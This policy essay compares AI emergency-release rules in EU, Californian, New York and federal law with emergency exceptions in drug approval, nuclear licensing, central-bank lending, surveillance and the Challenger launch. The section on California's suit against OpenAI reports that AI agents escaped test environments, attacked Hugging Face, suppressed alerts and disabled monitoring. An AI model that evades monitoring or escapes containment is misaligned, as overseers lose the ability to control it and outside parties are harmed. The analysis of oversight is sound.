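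The Act's exemption for research is narrower. It covers testing and development before a model or system goes on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions. The developer in Case B could work on a copy of the water company's software in its laboratory, but the exemption would not cover an intervention on the live network.

### What general-purpose models must do instead

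The AI Act distinguishes general-purpose models from the systems that companies build with them, and Articles 46 and 5(3) cover systems. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to evaluate and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. They don't need the Commission's consent before releasing a model, but the Commission alone enforces these duties. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

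The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The European Union noted in its July amendments that the code has limited legal effect. Following it doesn't automatically prove compliance, but developers may rely on a code that the Commission has judged adequate.

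A signatory must give the AI Office a Model Report by the time it places a model on the market. The report describes the model, the risk assessment, the safeguards and the reasons for going ahead. The signatory may send it up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith and promptly receives a shorter interim report. The interim report must give the reasons for release and any important changes in the risks.

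The delay is meant to make releases easier, so a developer doesn't have to show an emergency to use it. A company with a fixed launch date may use it, as may one helping a hospital. But the delay applies only to the full report, and the developer must still have assessed the risks and found them acceptable before release. The developer in Case B has not done this.

Lending the model for free wouldn't avoid these duties. The amended Act counts supply "in the course of a commercial activity" as making a model available, whether or not anyone pays. A two-week loan from an AI company to a European water company would very probably count, especially if the water company was already a customer.

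The code also allows a developer to omit independent outside evaluation if the new model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as a model that has already gone through the full process. The developer may also omit it after searching early for qualified evaluators and finding none. The code's example of an adequate search is a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then explain in the Model Report why no outside evaluator took part.

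A developer can justify the second omission by a shortage of evaluators, but not by a shortage of time. In Case B the developer has two weeks of ordinary review left and attackers are already at work. If it began looking for an evaluator today, a four-week call would end two weeks after the ordinary review. If it had begun a month earlier and found nobody, it could omit the evaluation whether or not there was an attack. The rule is sensible because it prevents a company from creating the excuse by delaying its search.

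The rules are stricter in one respect for changes to an existing model. If a developer deliberately changes a model in a way that materially undermines its earlier safety case, it must reassess the risks and update the Model Report before the changed version goes on the market. A filter like the one in Case A should normally strengthen the safety case, so the developer could install it before completing those steps. If the engineers have reason to fear that the filter opens another gap, the developer can no longer use that argument to install it first.

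### California's duty to keep one's own promises

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, applies its strictest duties to developers of very large models with annual revenue above $500 million. They must write, publish and comply with a safety framework, and the law makes no exception to this duty for emergencies. A developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can seek. Failing to comply is not a crime. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

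The law lets each developer decide what its framework requires. A company that reserves the right to release a model without its safety committee's agreement, as OpenAI does, can do so without violating its framework, but a company that promises never to do so violates its framework the first time it makes an exception, even to save lives. Penalizing violations therefore gives every company a reason to promise less.

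A developer may also change the framework, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Suppose a company loosens a requirement on Friday, lends out a model on Saturday and publishes the new text four weeks later. It has met the deadline, but its public framework was inaccurate for those four weeks. The attorney general could argue that the company had to comply with the version that was public at the time. That seems right, since the duty to publish would otherwise protect nobody during those weeks, but the statute doesn't expressly settle the point.

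Under SB 53, a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model. The largest developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report and state how far outside evaluators were involved. The law defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, so the loan in Case B would count unless its main purpose was to develop or evaluate the model.

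This would slow the developer by an hour or two rather than two weeks, because the law requires it to publish a report but not to wait for an answer. The developer may leave out information to protect cybersecurity or public safety, including the name of the company it is helping, which the attackers could otherwise learn. It must describe and justify the omissions as far as it safely can and keep the full text for five years. The result is close to a decision log, but the developer does not have to record who approved the loan or when it will end.

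Internal use is less visible. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, the largest developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. An exception that let employees use an unreviewed model for a weekend might get only one sentence in that summary, or might not appear at all.

### New York and Illinois

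New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban could have made an emergency exception necessary, because in a case such as B somebody would have had to decide whether the benefit made the risk reasonable. The legislature dropped the ban after negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul and moved the law towards California's approach, in which developers publish their safety framework and are accountable for following it.

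The New York law creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Like California's law, it lets a developer go ahead without the state's consent, so neither law has a procedure for urgent consent.

Illinois's Senate Bill 315 goes further by providing for audits from 2028. An auditor reads records that the public never sees, and so could find a weekend exception that does not appear in a published report. An auditor who checks only that a company has a framework will miss an unrecorded exception, so the audit needs to start from a list of every model that employees or customers used and look for the sign-off on each.

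The EU code, California and New York all require developers to report serious incidents, with very different deadlines.

| Rules | Event | Deadline for first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| EU Code of Practice | A person's death | 10 days |
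| EU Code of Practice | Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| California, SB 53 | Incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| New York, RAISE Act | Safety incident | 72 hours |

These deadlines start when something goes wrong or when the developer learns of it, not when the developer makes an exception. A developer could lend out an unreviewed model and, if nothing went wrong, owe nobody an incident report, even if the decision was reckless. If regulators hear only about exceptions that end in harm, they can't tell how often companies take the same risk without harm resulting.

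California's definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. Most of its categories require death, injury or a catastrophe. Another covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and began in a test of hacking ability. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether it met the definition.

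### Government agencies that use AI

The US government has written broader exceptions for itself. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, sets minimum practices for federal agencies whose AI has a major effect on people's rights or safety. These practices include testing before use, an impact assessment, continued monitoring and human oversight. Agencies had a year to adopt them.

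An agency's chief AI officer may waive one or more of these practices for a particular system. The officer must first assess that system's risks in context and determine in writing that following the practice would either increase risks to safety or rights overall or unacceptably impede critical agency operations. The agency must track its waivers, reconsider them when circumstances change, and report them to the budget office. It also publishes summaries of them.

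The first ground matches the idea of an emergency exception almost exactly. For example, a disaster agency may have a tool that finds stranded people in aerial photographs. If testing it would take a week and the flood lasts three days, waiting for the test increases the danger. The second ground is wider, because an agency short of staff might call almost any delay an impediment to critical operations. A permanent shortage could then justify a permanent waiver.

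The officer who grants the waiver works for the agency that wants to use the system. The budget office is outside the agency but part of the same administration, and it learns of the waiver but doesn't have to approve it. Publication lets journalists and members of Congress question the decision. The memorandum doesn't cover national security systems, where the pressure to skip a test may be strongest.

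The Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, rewritten in January 2023, requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve these weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense may waive the senior officials' review, but not the legal review.

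This is a true emergency exception with two useful limits. Only one named senior official can grant it, not the commander who wants the weapon, and a legal check is still required in every emergency. But a weapon that is lawful in principle can still mistake a bus for a troop carrier, and a lawyer is unlikely to discover this without the engineers' tests. No outsider has to approve the exception, though Congress has required annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

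The department's attitude to such checks changed in January 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a new AI strategy. He called for a wartime approach to bureaucratic obstacles, which he said included testing and certification, and ordered the creation of a body that could waive requirements not set by statute. Directive 3000.09 is department policy, not statute, so on a broad reading of that power, its senior review could be waived out of a general wish for speed, without the urgent military need that the directive itself requires.

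### California's suit against OpenAI

A developer can also face liability for its public statements about safety, whatever its framework allows. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the July attack on Hugging Face. Huo (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that Bonta's office began investigating after the attack. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

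The state makes two main claims, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). One is that OpenAI created a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable danger to the community, by failing to secure and monitor its tests. The other is that it violated the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unfair and fraudulent business practices. Neither law is specific to AI, and neither requires the state to prove that OpenAI departed from its framework.

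In his case about safety statements, Bonta challenges OpenAI's assurance to the public that its tests took place under strict controls and constant oversight. He alleges that the company ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped the test environment before the attack, which he calls one of 80 known incidents. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his office as saying that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous.

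The complaint also uses OpenAI's own disclosures. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta cites the company's report in early October that agents working inside it had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. He also cites OpenAI research, published a month later, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Using these disclosures in a lawsuit could discourage other companies from publishing similar findings, but Bonta also complains of a lack of transparency, so withholding them would not be safe either.

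Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the allegedly risky ones. Bonk (2026), in *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, adds that the state seeks monitoring, secure test environments and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. The size of the penalty depends on what the court counts. If each of the 80 incidents were one violation, the total would be:

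80 × $2,500 = $200,000

If the court instead counted one violation for each of a million users misled by a false statement, the total would be $2.5 billion. Safety statements reach far more people than safety failures do, so the deception claim could be much more expensive.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents act against its instructions. He added that it would continue to work with the attorney general on industry-wide safety standards.

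The reply has some force as a complaint about fairness, since Anthropic's models also broke into outside organisations during tests, but it is a weaker answer to the allegation of deception. If OpenAI promised constant oversight and did not provide it, similar trouble at its rivals would not make the promise true. A judge may decide that the improvements since July make a strict order unnecessary, but they can't show what OpenAI knew when it made the earlier statements.

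The July attack did not involve an emergency exception, but the case could affect companies that make such exceptions. Suppose a developer states on its website that every model passes a safety review before anyone outside the company uses it. Lending an unreviewed model to a water company may be defensible, but it would make that statement false. Publishing the exception or promptly correcting the statement would remove much of the risk of a deception claim. SB 53 separately prohibits large developers from making materially misleading statements about their compliance with their frameworks, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

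The nuisance claim doesn't depend on what a company promised. California courts weigh the seriousness of the harm against the social value of the conduct. A developer that damaged a third party's network while helping to stop an attack on the water supply could therefore point to the people it was trying to protect. A developer rushing to meet a launch date would have much less social value to point to.

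If Bonta wins the order he wants, secure test environments and monitoring would be legal obligations for OpenAI rather than company policy. Its chief executive could no longer set them aside in a crisis by accepting the remaining risk. Unless the judge wrote an emergency exception into the order, OpenAI would have to return to court to ask for one.

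## How do other high-risk fields handle emergency exceptions?

Several US laws let people act before getting the usual approval, or on weaker evidence than that approval normally requires, if they report to someone else soon afterward. A nuclear plant must tell its regulator within one hour, a doctor must tell an ethics board within five working days, and the Federal Reserve must report to Congress within seven days. NASA had no comparable rule when a manager waived a launch constraint on the Space Shuttle's boosters six times in a row before the 1986 Challenger accident.

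### Emergency Use Authorization for drugs

The closest parallel to an emergency exception for an AI model is the Emergency Use Authorization, which allows the use of drugs, vaccines and medical devices that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has not approved. Normally a company can't market a drug without the FDA's approval, as the Congressional Research Service's *Emergency Use Authorization and FDA's Related Authorities* (2018) explains. In an emergency the company still needs the agency's permission, but the agency lowers its standard of evidence.

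Under the U.S. Code's *Authorization for medical products for use in emergencies*, the health secretary must first declare that circumstances justify emergency use. The declaration can be based on a public health emergency, a heightened risk of attack on the country or its forces, or a material threat that the government has identified. A "significant potential" for an emergency is enough, so officials can prepare before anyone falls ill.

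The FDA, which exercises the secretary's power to authorise products, then applies separate criteria. The disease must be serious or life-threatening, and there must be no adequate, approved and available alternative. It must also be reasonable to believe that the product may be effective and that its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks. Ordinary approval requires substantial evidence from well-controlled trials that a drug works, but for emergency use the FDA considers whatever trial data exist and can act without any.

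With the decision split this way, the secretary can't make a poor drug acceptable just by declaring an emergency, at least on paper. The separation is incomplete because the FDA is part of the secretary's department. But in Case B, where a developer wants to lend an unreviewed model to water companies under attack, the same chief executive could decide both that there is an emergency and that the model is good enough.

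The authorisation comes with conditions. As far as the emergency allows, the FDA must ensure that doctors and patients know the product's significant risks, what remains unknown and what the alternatives are, and that patients know they may refuse it. Manufacturers must keep records, and harmful effects must be monitored and reported. The agency can also restrict who distributes the product and which patients receive it.

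The FDA must promptly publish each authorisation with its reasons, although the law sets no specific deadline. It must review authorisations periodically and may revoke one when the criteria no longer hold. An authorisation has no fixed expiry date and can last as long as the declaration does. After a year, the government must explain to the manufacturer in writing what is preventing ordinary approval and what both sides will do about it. Courts have little power to intervene because Congress left these decisions to the agency's discretion.

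### Hydroxychloroquine in 2020

On 28 March 2020, the FDA authorised hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine, two malaria drugs, for hospital patients with Covid-19. President Trump had publicly promoted hydroxychloroquine. The evidence came mostly from laboratory experiments and reports on small groups of patients. Rick Bright, who led the agency that requested the authorisation, later said in a whistleblower complaint that administration officials had pushed for much wider access to the drugs.

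The authorisation covered supplies from the national stockpile, and only for patients who couldn't take part in a clinical trial. Without the restriction on patients, people would have had less reason to join a trial and risk receiving no drug, and it would have taken longer to find out whether the drugs worked.

The most important evidence came from RECOVERY, a British trial that randomly assigned hospital patients to treatments. Results released in early June showed that 25.7% of the 1,542 patients who received hydroxychloroquine had died within 28 days, compared with 23.5% of the 3,132 who received usual care. The difference could have been due to chance, but the result made a substantial benefit very unlikely. The FDA revoked the authorisation on 15 June, 79 days after issuing it. The agency concluded that the drugs were unlikely to be effective and that their possible benefits no longer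 outweighed risks such as serious heart problems.

The episode supports both sides of the argument about lower standards. The FDA reversed itself in under three months, which is quick for a regulator, and published its reasons. But it had permitted the drugs on weak evidence, under political pressure, and its reversal relied heavily on a trial that another country had organised. That trial might not have happened if everyone had treated the authorisation as settling whether the drugs worked.

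Revocation also had limited effects, because doctors could still prescribe hydroxychloroquine, which the FDA had long ago approved for other diseases. A 2005 law protects manufacturers from most lawsuits over harm from emergency products and directs injured patients to a federal compensation fund.

### Treating a patient before the ethics board has met

A hospital testing a new drug needs approval from an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that protects research participants. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Exemptions from IRB requirement* (1981) lets a doctor use an experimental drug or device without this approval in an emergency. The doctor must report the use to the board within five working days, and the board must review any later use at the same institution.

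Under the definition of emergency use that Michigan State University reproduces, the patient must be in a life-threatening situation, there must be no standard acceptable treatment available, and there must be too little time to get the board's approval. A hospital therefore can't invoke the exception just because its board meets rarely and the paperwork is tedious.

According to Columbia University's *Emergency Use*, a doctor who wants to use an experimental drug in an emergency still needs an FDA official to authorise the treatment, usually by telephone. The doctor then has 15 working days to send the written request. The doctor must judge that the drug probably poses no greater risk to the patient than the disease does, and the FDA must determine that the patient can't get the drug through an existing study. The FDA's review is expedited, and the ethics board reviews the treatment afterwards.

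*Regulatory Information*, archived FDA guidance, describes a separate rule for when a patient can't consent and treatment can't wait. A doctor who isn't involved in the study should confirm beforehand that the conditions for going ahead are met. If there isn't time for that, the treating doctor decides alone, and an independent doctor must evaluate the decision in writing within five working days.

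An equivalent rule for Case B would let the developer help one water company immediately but require a review before it helped a second, which would limit how far a mistake could spread. However, a water company may serve a million people, so even one use could do far more damage than a failed treatment. The rule would also be hard to follow if attackers disabled another company every few hours. The FDA faced a similar problem with second patients, and its guidance accepts that a hospital shouldn't refuse emergency treatment merely because the board has had no time to meet.

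A late report doesn't make the treatment illegal in retrospect, and the board can't undo it. But the FDA can disqualify researchers who repeatedly or deliberately break its rules, and they lose access to experimental drugs.

### A nuclear operator's departure from the licence

Part of a reactor core melted in the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. During the emergency, operators needed to shut off tanks that could have pushed nitrogen into the core, but the plant's technical specifications, the operating limits in its licence, prohibited this. Nobody had foreseen the situation when the plant was licensed. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1982) used this example to argue for an emergency exception. It wrote that its rules allowed no deviations and that operators were understandably reluctant to break them, even to protect the public.

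The resulting rule, paragraph 50.54(x) of the Code of Federal Regulations, permits "reasonable action" that departs from the licence in an emergency. The action must be immediately needed to protect public health and safety, and no alternative within the licence that would give adequate or equivalent protection may be immediately apparent. Under paragraph (y), at least a licensed senior operator must approve the departure beforehand. The commission has kept nearly the same wording in its newer reactor rules, under *Facility licensee requirements*.

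The requirement to look for a permitted alternative would matter in Case A, where a developer wants to install an untested filter because its chat model can help people make a biological weapon. The developer could stop the danger without breaking any rule by withdrawing the model. Under a clause like the nuclear one, it could install the filter only if withdrawal would not adequately protect the public, for instance because the hospitals that rely on the model had no safe substitute that night.

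### Why the nuclear regulator did not ask for prior consent

After Three Mile Island, a review group recommended that the most senior people available from both the plant and the commission agree to any departure from the licence. The commission rejected this in its 1982 proposal. It argued that its consent would amount to changing a licence without the proper procedure and would shift responsibility for safety from the plant to the regulator. It added that its own staff on site might not be qualified to judge the action.

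These are good reasons when a valve has to close within minutes. They are weaker if the decision can wait a few hours, and the commission did not intend the exception for situations that left time to amend the licence. In Case B, an expedited review would take three days. Whether that is too long depends on how much damage the attackers would do in the meantime, which the developer would have to estimate.

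The Code of Federal Regulations' *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* requires the operator to tell the commission within one hour of departing from the technical specifications. During the event, the operator must also report worsening conditions, the effects of protective measures and any plant behaviour that staff don't understand. If the commission asks, the operator must keep a line open continuously.

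The Code of Federal Regulations' *Licensee event report system* then requires a written report within 60 days. The report must explain what happened clearly enough for an expert who doesn't know the plant to understand, including times, known causes, human errors, safety consequences and planned corrections. It must also mention similar earlier events at the same plant, which makes it harder to present repeated departures as isolated events.

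In 1982 the commission said it would take enforcement action only if a departure had been unreasonable given all the circumstances of the emergency. This gives some protection to an operator who makes an honest mistake under pressure, but not to one who invents an emergency. The commission admitted that its draft gave little guidance on which situations would justify a departure or how its staff would judge one, and it asked the public for suggestions.

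Who should decide has remained less clear than the rule suggests. In 1982 one commissioner, Victor Gilinsky, wanted a senior operator to decide because ordinary operators had no training in the reasons behind the technical specifications. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's draft guidance *Clarified Requirements When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008) passes the decision to more senior managers if they are available. Those managers need no operator's licence and don't have to get a senior operator's agreement, so a manager with less expertise could decide alone, even though the rule began by requiring expertise.

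A separate clause covers national security emergencies, which Congress or the president must have established. It lets a plant's owner depart from the licence if this is immediately needed for national security objectives that the country's top command has set and passed on through the commission. The owner therefore can't use this clause on its own judgement, although it can use the ordinary emergency exception that way.

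### Emergency lending by the Federal Reserve

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, ordinarily lends to banks, but Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act lets it lend more widely during a financial crisis. *Exigent Circumstances* (Eveson, 2020) describes the section as requiring "unusual and exigent circumstances" and the votes of at least five members of the seven-seat Board of Governors.

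Members may be ill or out of reach during a crisis, so the U.S. Code allows the available members to act by unanimous vote, even if there are only two. According to PolicyRisk, a website that republishes and summarises federal law, they must find that they have tried every means of contacting the others and that acting sooner is necessary to prevent serious economic harm. They must record their findings and notify Congress. The loan must be payable on demand, so the full board can call it back. In March 2008, four governors used a version of this rule to approve emergency credit for the investment bank Bear Stearns because the fifth governor then in office was unavailable.

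The fallback settles what happens if the people who must decide can't be found, which the AI companies' published frameworks leave open. It also gives the smallest group the least lasting power. In Case B the equivalent would be access to a model on the developer's own computers, and the rest of the approving body could end that access the next morning.

During the 2008 crisis, the Federal Reserve could make these loans without anyone else's permission. The Treasury Department's *Additional Improvements for Financial Crisis Management* (2009) proposed requiring the "prior written approval" of the Treasury secretary. Congress adopted a version of this in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which requires the secretary's prior approval for each emergency programme but doesn't require it in writing. The act also barred the Federal Reserve from using its emergency lending power to rescue a single failing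 company.

The Federal Reserve must tell Congress about the lending soon afterwards. A 2008 law, reproduced by PolicyRisk, gave it seven days to send two congressional committees its justification for the lending and the terms. The Dodd-Frank Act kept the seven-day limit and added updates every 30 days. It also allowed the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine the lending programmes.

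Some politicians thought these limits were too weak. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve* (2020) quotes Jeb Hensarling, a former chairman of the House Financial Services Committee, as saying that the act "tried but failed" to rein in emergency lending. The House twice passed bills with tighter restrictions. Janet Yellen, then chair of the Federal Reserve, objected that the bills would essentially abolish the Fed's remaining ability to act in a crisis. Her successor, Jerome Powell, also opposed further limits.

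The pandemic gave some evidence that requiring outside consent need not cause dangerous delay. On 17 and 18 March 2020, the Federal Reserve announced three emergency programmes, all with the Treasury's approval. Consent was quick because both institutions wanted the programmes and had staff who knew the subject. That November, the Treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, decided to let several programmes expire at the end of the year, although the Federal Reserve said it would have preferred to keep them. An outside body whose consent is required can therefore end an exception earlier than the institution wants, for good reasons or political ones.

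People who object to a financial rescue have found it hard to get a remedy in court. In 2008, the Federal Reserve took almost 80% of the insurance company AIG in exchange for a loan. A federal judge ruled in 2015 that the Federal Reserve had no legal authority to take the shares, but awarded the former shareholders nothing because their shares would have been worthless without the loan. In 2017, an appeals court threw out the ruling because the shareholder who sued had no right to bring the claim.

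### Surveillance that starts before a judge agrees

Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, US agencies ordinarily need an order from a special court to wiretap a suspected foreign agent inside the country. The attorney general may authorise the wiretap first if an emergency leaves no time to obtain the order and the facts would support one. The attorney general, or someone acting for them, must inform a judge of the court at the time of the authorisation. A full application must follow as soon as practicable, and within seven days at most.

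The surveillance must stop as soon as the agency has the information it wanted, the judge refuses the application or seven days pass without an order. By contrast, the EU's rule on live face recognition doesn't clearly require police to stop while they wait for an answer.

If the court doesn't approve the wiretap, the government generally can't use what it heard as evidence or in other official proceedings. It also can't use or disclose information about Americans without their consent, except with the attorney general's approval when someone faces death or serious injury. The judge must normally notify the Americans named in the application, though the government can ask the court to postpone or drop the notice. Officials who knowingly conduct illegal surveillance can be prosecuted.

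Taking away the benefit works as a sanction even when nobody can prove bad faith. It would be harder to apply to an AI model, because a developer might return the fee for an unauthorised loan but would keep the new customer's goodwill and what its engineers had learned.

The attorney general also has to tell Congress how many emergency wiretaps there were and how many the court later approved or refused. Congress can use those numbers to notice if emergencies become routine, but AI regulators have no such figures for emergency exceptions to safety sign-off.

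Congress has extended the government's deadline from 24 hours in 1978 to 72 hours in 2001 and seven days in 2008. A longer deadline allows for more careful applications, but the government can now keep a suspect under surveillance for a week before a judge rules.

The judge also depends heavily on the agency's account of the facts. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in the four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. These were ordinary applications, so an emergency deadline doesn't explain the errors. A court that sees only the agency's file can miss a false or incomplete statement whether it reads the file before the wiretap or a week later.

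### Six waivers before Challenger

The Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the two solid rocket boosters, where rubber rings called O-rings were supposed to form a seal. The Rogers Commission, which President Reagan appointed to investigate, published its report that June.

NASA had known for years that hot gas sometimes damaged the seals. After a flight in April 1985, engineers found that the main seal in a booster's nozzle joint had failed and that gas had started to erode the backup. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, then imposed a launch constraint. The commission described such constraints as safety problems serious enough to justify not launching.

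The commission found that Mulloy then waived the constraint for six consecutive flights before Challenger's last. It also found that the senior officials who approved that last flight knew about neither the constraint nor the waivers. The joint that failed in the accident was not the nozzle joint, but it relied on the same kind of seal.

None of the waivers was an emergency exception, because nobody claimed that it would be dangerous to leave the Shuttle on the ground. They were repeated decisions to live with a known fault while engineers worked on a repair. Each successful flight made the next waiver easier to defend, although it proved little. Even if each launch had carried a one-in-ten chance of disaster, six in a row would have succeeded slightly more than half the time:

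(1 − 0.1)⁶ ≈ 0.53

The commission concluded that the waivers appeared to have come "at the expense of flight safety". NASA had no system that required every level of management to consider launch constraints and waivers. The person who imposed the constraint could lift it without the agreement of anyone outside his project.

More information might not have been enough. The commission also found that a briefing at NASA headquarters in August 1985 had described the damage to the seals in enough detail to require repairs before the next flight, yet the flights continued. On the night before the accident, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended against launching in the cold weather. Their managers overruled them after NASA officials challenged the recommendation, and the officials who made the final launch decision didn't hear of the dispute.

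*The Challenger Launch Decision*, a 1996 book by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, argues that managers followed NASA's procedures and gradually came to see damage as normal because the Shuttle kept returning safely. Vaughan disputed the idea that they had knowingly broken the rules to keep to a schedule. If she is right, punishing rule-breakers would not have prevented the accident. A limit on how often one manager could waive the same constraint might have, because someone new would have had to examine the problem before the seventh flight.

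After the accident, NASA grounded the Shuttle for 32 months, redesigned the joints and created a safety office that reported directly to the head of the agency.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Most of these exceptions depend on a public body with the authority to judge them. A nuclear operator can reach the regulator at any hour, and the regulator can revoke the plant's licence, which it issued. A doctor can telephone an FDA official who decides whether an experimental drug may be used. In the United States no agency has to approve a general-purpose AI model before release, so the developer in Case B has no equivalent official to call. Requiring notice within an hour would achieve little if nobody who received it could assess it.

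The FDA was also able to revoke its authorisation of hydroxychloroquine because researchers agreed on how to test a drug. They could compare deaths among patients who did and didn't receive it, and nearly 5,000 patients were enough for a fairly clear answer. Nuclear engineers can compare a reactor's pressure with a written limit. AI developers have no agreed test for whether a model is safe to lend to a water company. Two weeks without trouble could mean that the model was safe or that the danger was too rare to appear in that time.

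Another difference is that reviewers in these fields can still stop the activity. The Federal Reserve can call in a loan, a judge can end a wiretap, and the FDA can prevent the next patient from receiving a drug. An earlier patient may already have died, and the agents have already heard the conversation, but the activity doesn't continue. Once a developer has published a model's weights, reviewers can punish the developer or discourage the next release, but they can't withdraw the weights.

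The rules for emergency lending and surveillance are useful models for access that the developer can cut off, but not for an open release. For an open release, it would be easier to defend allowing no emergency exceptions, as in a field where harm is irreversible.

The people who make the decision also have different incentives. A nuclear operator who departs from the licence is normally trying to bring a reactor under control, and may ruin expensive equipment by doing so. A doctor who treats one dying patient has little to gain financially. An AI developer that releases a model early may gain customers, publicity and an advantage over its rivals. Its position is more like that of NASA, whose managers were under pressure to keep up an ambitious launch schedule. A clause that relies on a nuclear operator's good faith may therefore be too generous to a company with a product to sell.

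The exceptions also differ in scale. An ethics board's exception covers one patient and a nuclear operator's covers one plant, whereas a general release can give millions of people access to a model within a day. Releasing a model to one group of defenders is closer to the medical and nuclear cases, provided the developer really does limit access to that group.

### The six cases side by side

| Case | Trigger | Who invokes it | Outside consent first? | Deadline for notice | Later review | Penalty or remedy |
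|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency Use Authorization | Actual or potential emergency; no adequate approved alternative | FDA, after the health secretary's declaration | The manufacturer needs the FDA's consent | Prompt publication, with no fixed number of days | Periodic review by the FDA; written explanation after a year | Revision or revocation |
| Experimental treatment | Threat to life; no standard treatment; no time for the ethics board | Treating doctor | For drugs, the FDA's, usually by telephone; not the ethics board's | 5 working days to the board; 15 to send the FDA a written request | Board reviews any later use | FDA can disqualify repeat or deliberate offenders |
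| Nuclear plant | Immediate need to protect the public; no adequate permitted action apparent | Licensed senior operator or a superior | No | 1 hour | Written report within 60 days | Enforcement if the action was unreasonable |
| Federal Reserve lending | Unusual and exigent circumstances | Five governors, or as few as two if the others can't be reached | Treasury secretary's | 7 days to Congress | Updates every 30 days; possible audit | Loans can be called in; little success in court |
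| Foreign-intelligence wiretap | No time for a court order that the facts would support | Attorney general | No | Judge informed at once; application within 7 days | Court approves or refuses | Wiretap ends; strict limits on using the information |
| Shuttle launch constraint | No emergency | Booster project manager | No | None | None that reached every level of management | None set in advance; fleet grounded after the accident |

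## Should an emergency exception need outside review?

A developer that wants to release an unreviewed model in an emergency should normally get agreement from someone outside the company first. It should go ahead without that agreement only if no competent reviewer can answer within hours and it can still cut off access later. It should be free to restrict a model immediately, without asking anyone outside. In either case, an outsider should examine the decision afterwards. An AI company is a poor judge of its own exceptions because it can profit from them. However, it is hard to find a reviewer who is quick, skilled and independent. Most of the theory is about presidents and parliaments, and only some of it applies to a private company.

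### Four positions

On the strictest view, every emergency action needs prior consent, even a restriction. People in a crisis struggle to notice their own mistakes, and those who would gain from an exception tend to see emergencies too readily. Requiring consent for everything also avoids arguments about how to classify an action. Such an argument could arise in Case A, where the overnight filter for the hospitals' chat model is both a restriction and an untested change. Anthropic's draft federal bill applies this reasoning to the government by requiring the Commerce Department to ask a judge before halting a model.

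Others would require prior consent for a release but not for a restriction. A bad release is usually harder to reverse than a mistaken pause, so it needs the stronger check. An engineer who has to ask permission to stop a dangerous model will sometimes wait too long. Article 46 of the EU's AI Act is close to this position for private companies, which need an authority's permission to use a high-risk system early but can disable it at any time.

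An emergency rule can let the person on the spot act first, then require them to explain the decision to an outside reviewer. This suits emergencies in which minutes matter. The reviewer can also study the full record, whereas someone asked for consent during the emergency hears a hurried summary from the people seeking it. US nuclear operators work under such a rule.

Finally, the developer could decide alone. It knows its model better than anyone else, it can act immediately, and it can't blame a reviewer if things go wrong. The US nuclear regulator made this last argument when it declined to require its own consent to emergency exceptions. OpenAI's April 2025 framework also leaves the decision inside the company.

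### Who declares the emergency?

Ferejohn and Pasquino (2004), in *The Law of the Exception*, classify emergency powers and emphasize whether the body that declares an emergency is also the one that acts in it. The Roman Republic separated these roles. Ackerman (2004), in *The Emergency Constitution*, explains that the Senate could propose that the consuls, Rome's two chief executives, appoint a dictator with emergency powers. The consul who made the appointment could not choose himself, so he had good reason to resist unless the danger was real. The dictator served for at most six months. Rome named about ninety dictators over three centuries, and according to Ackerman none broke the time limit.

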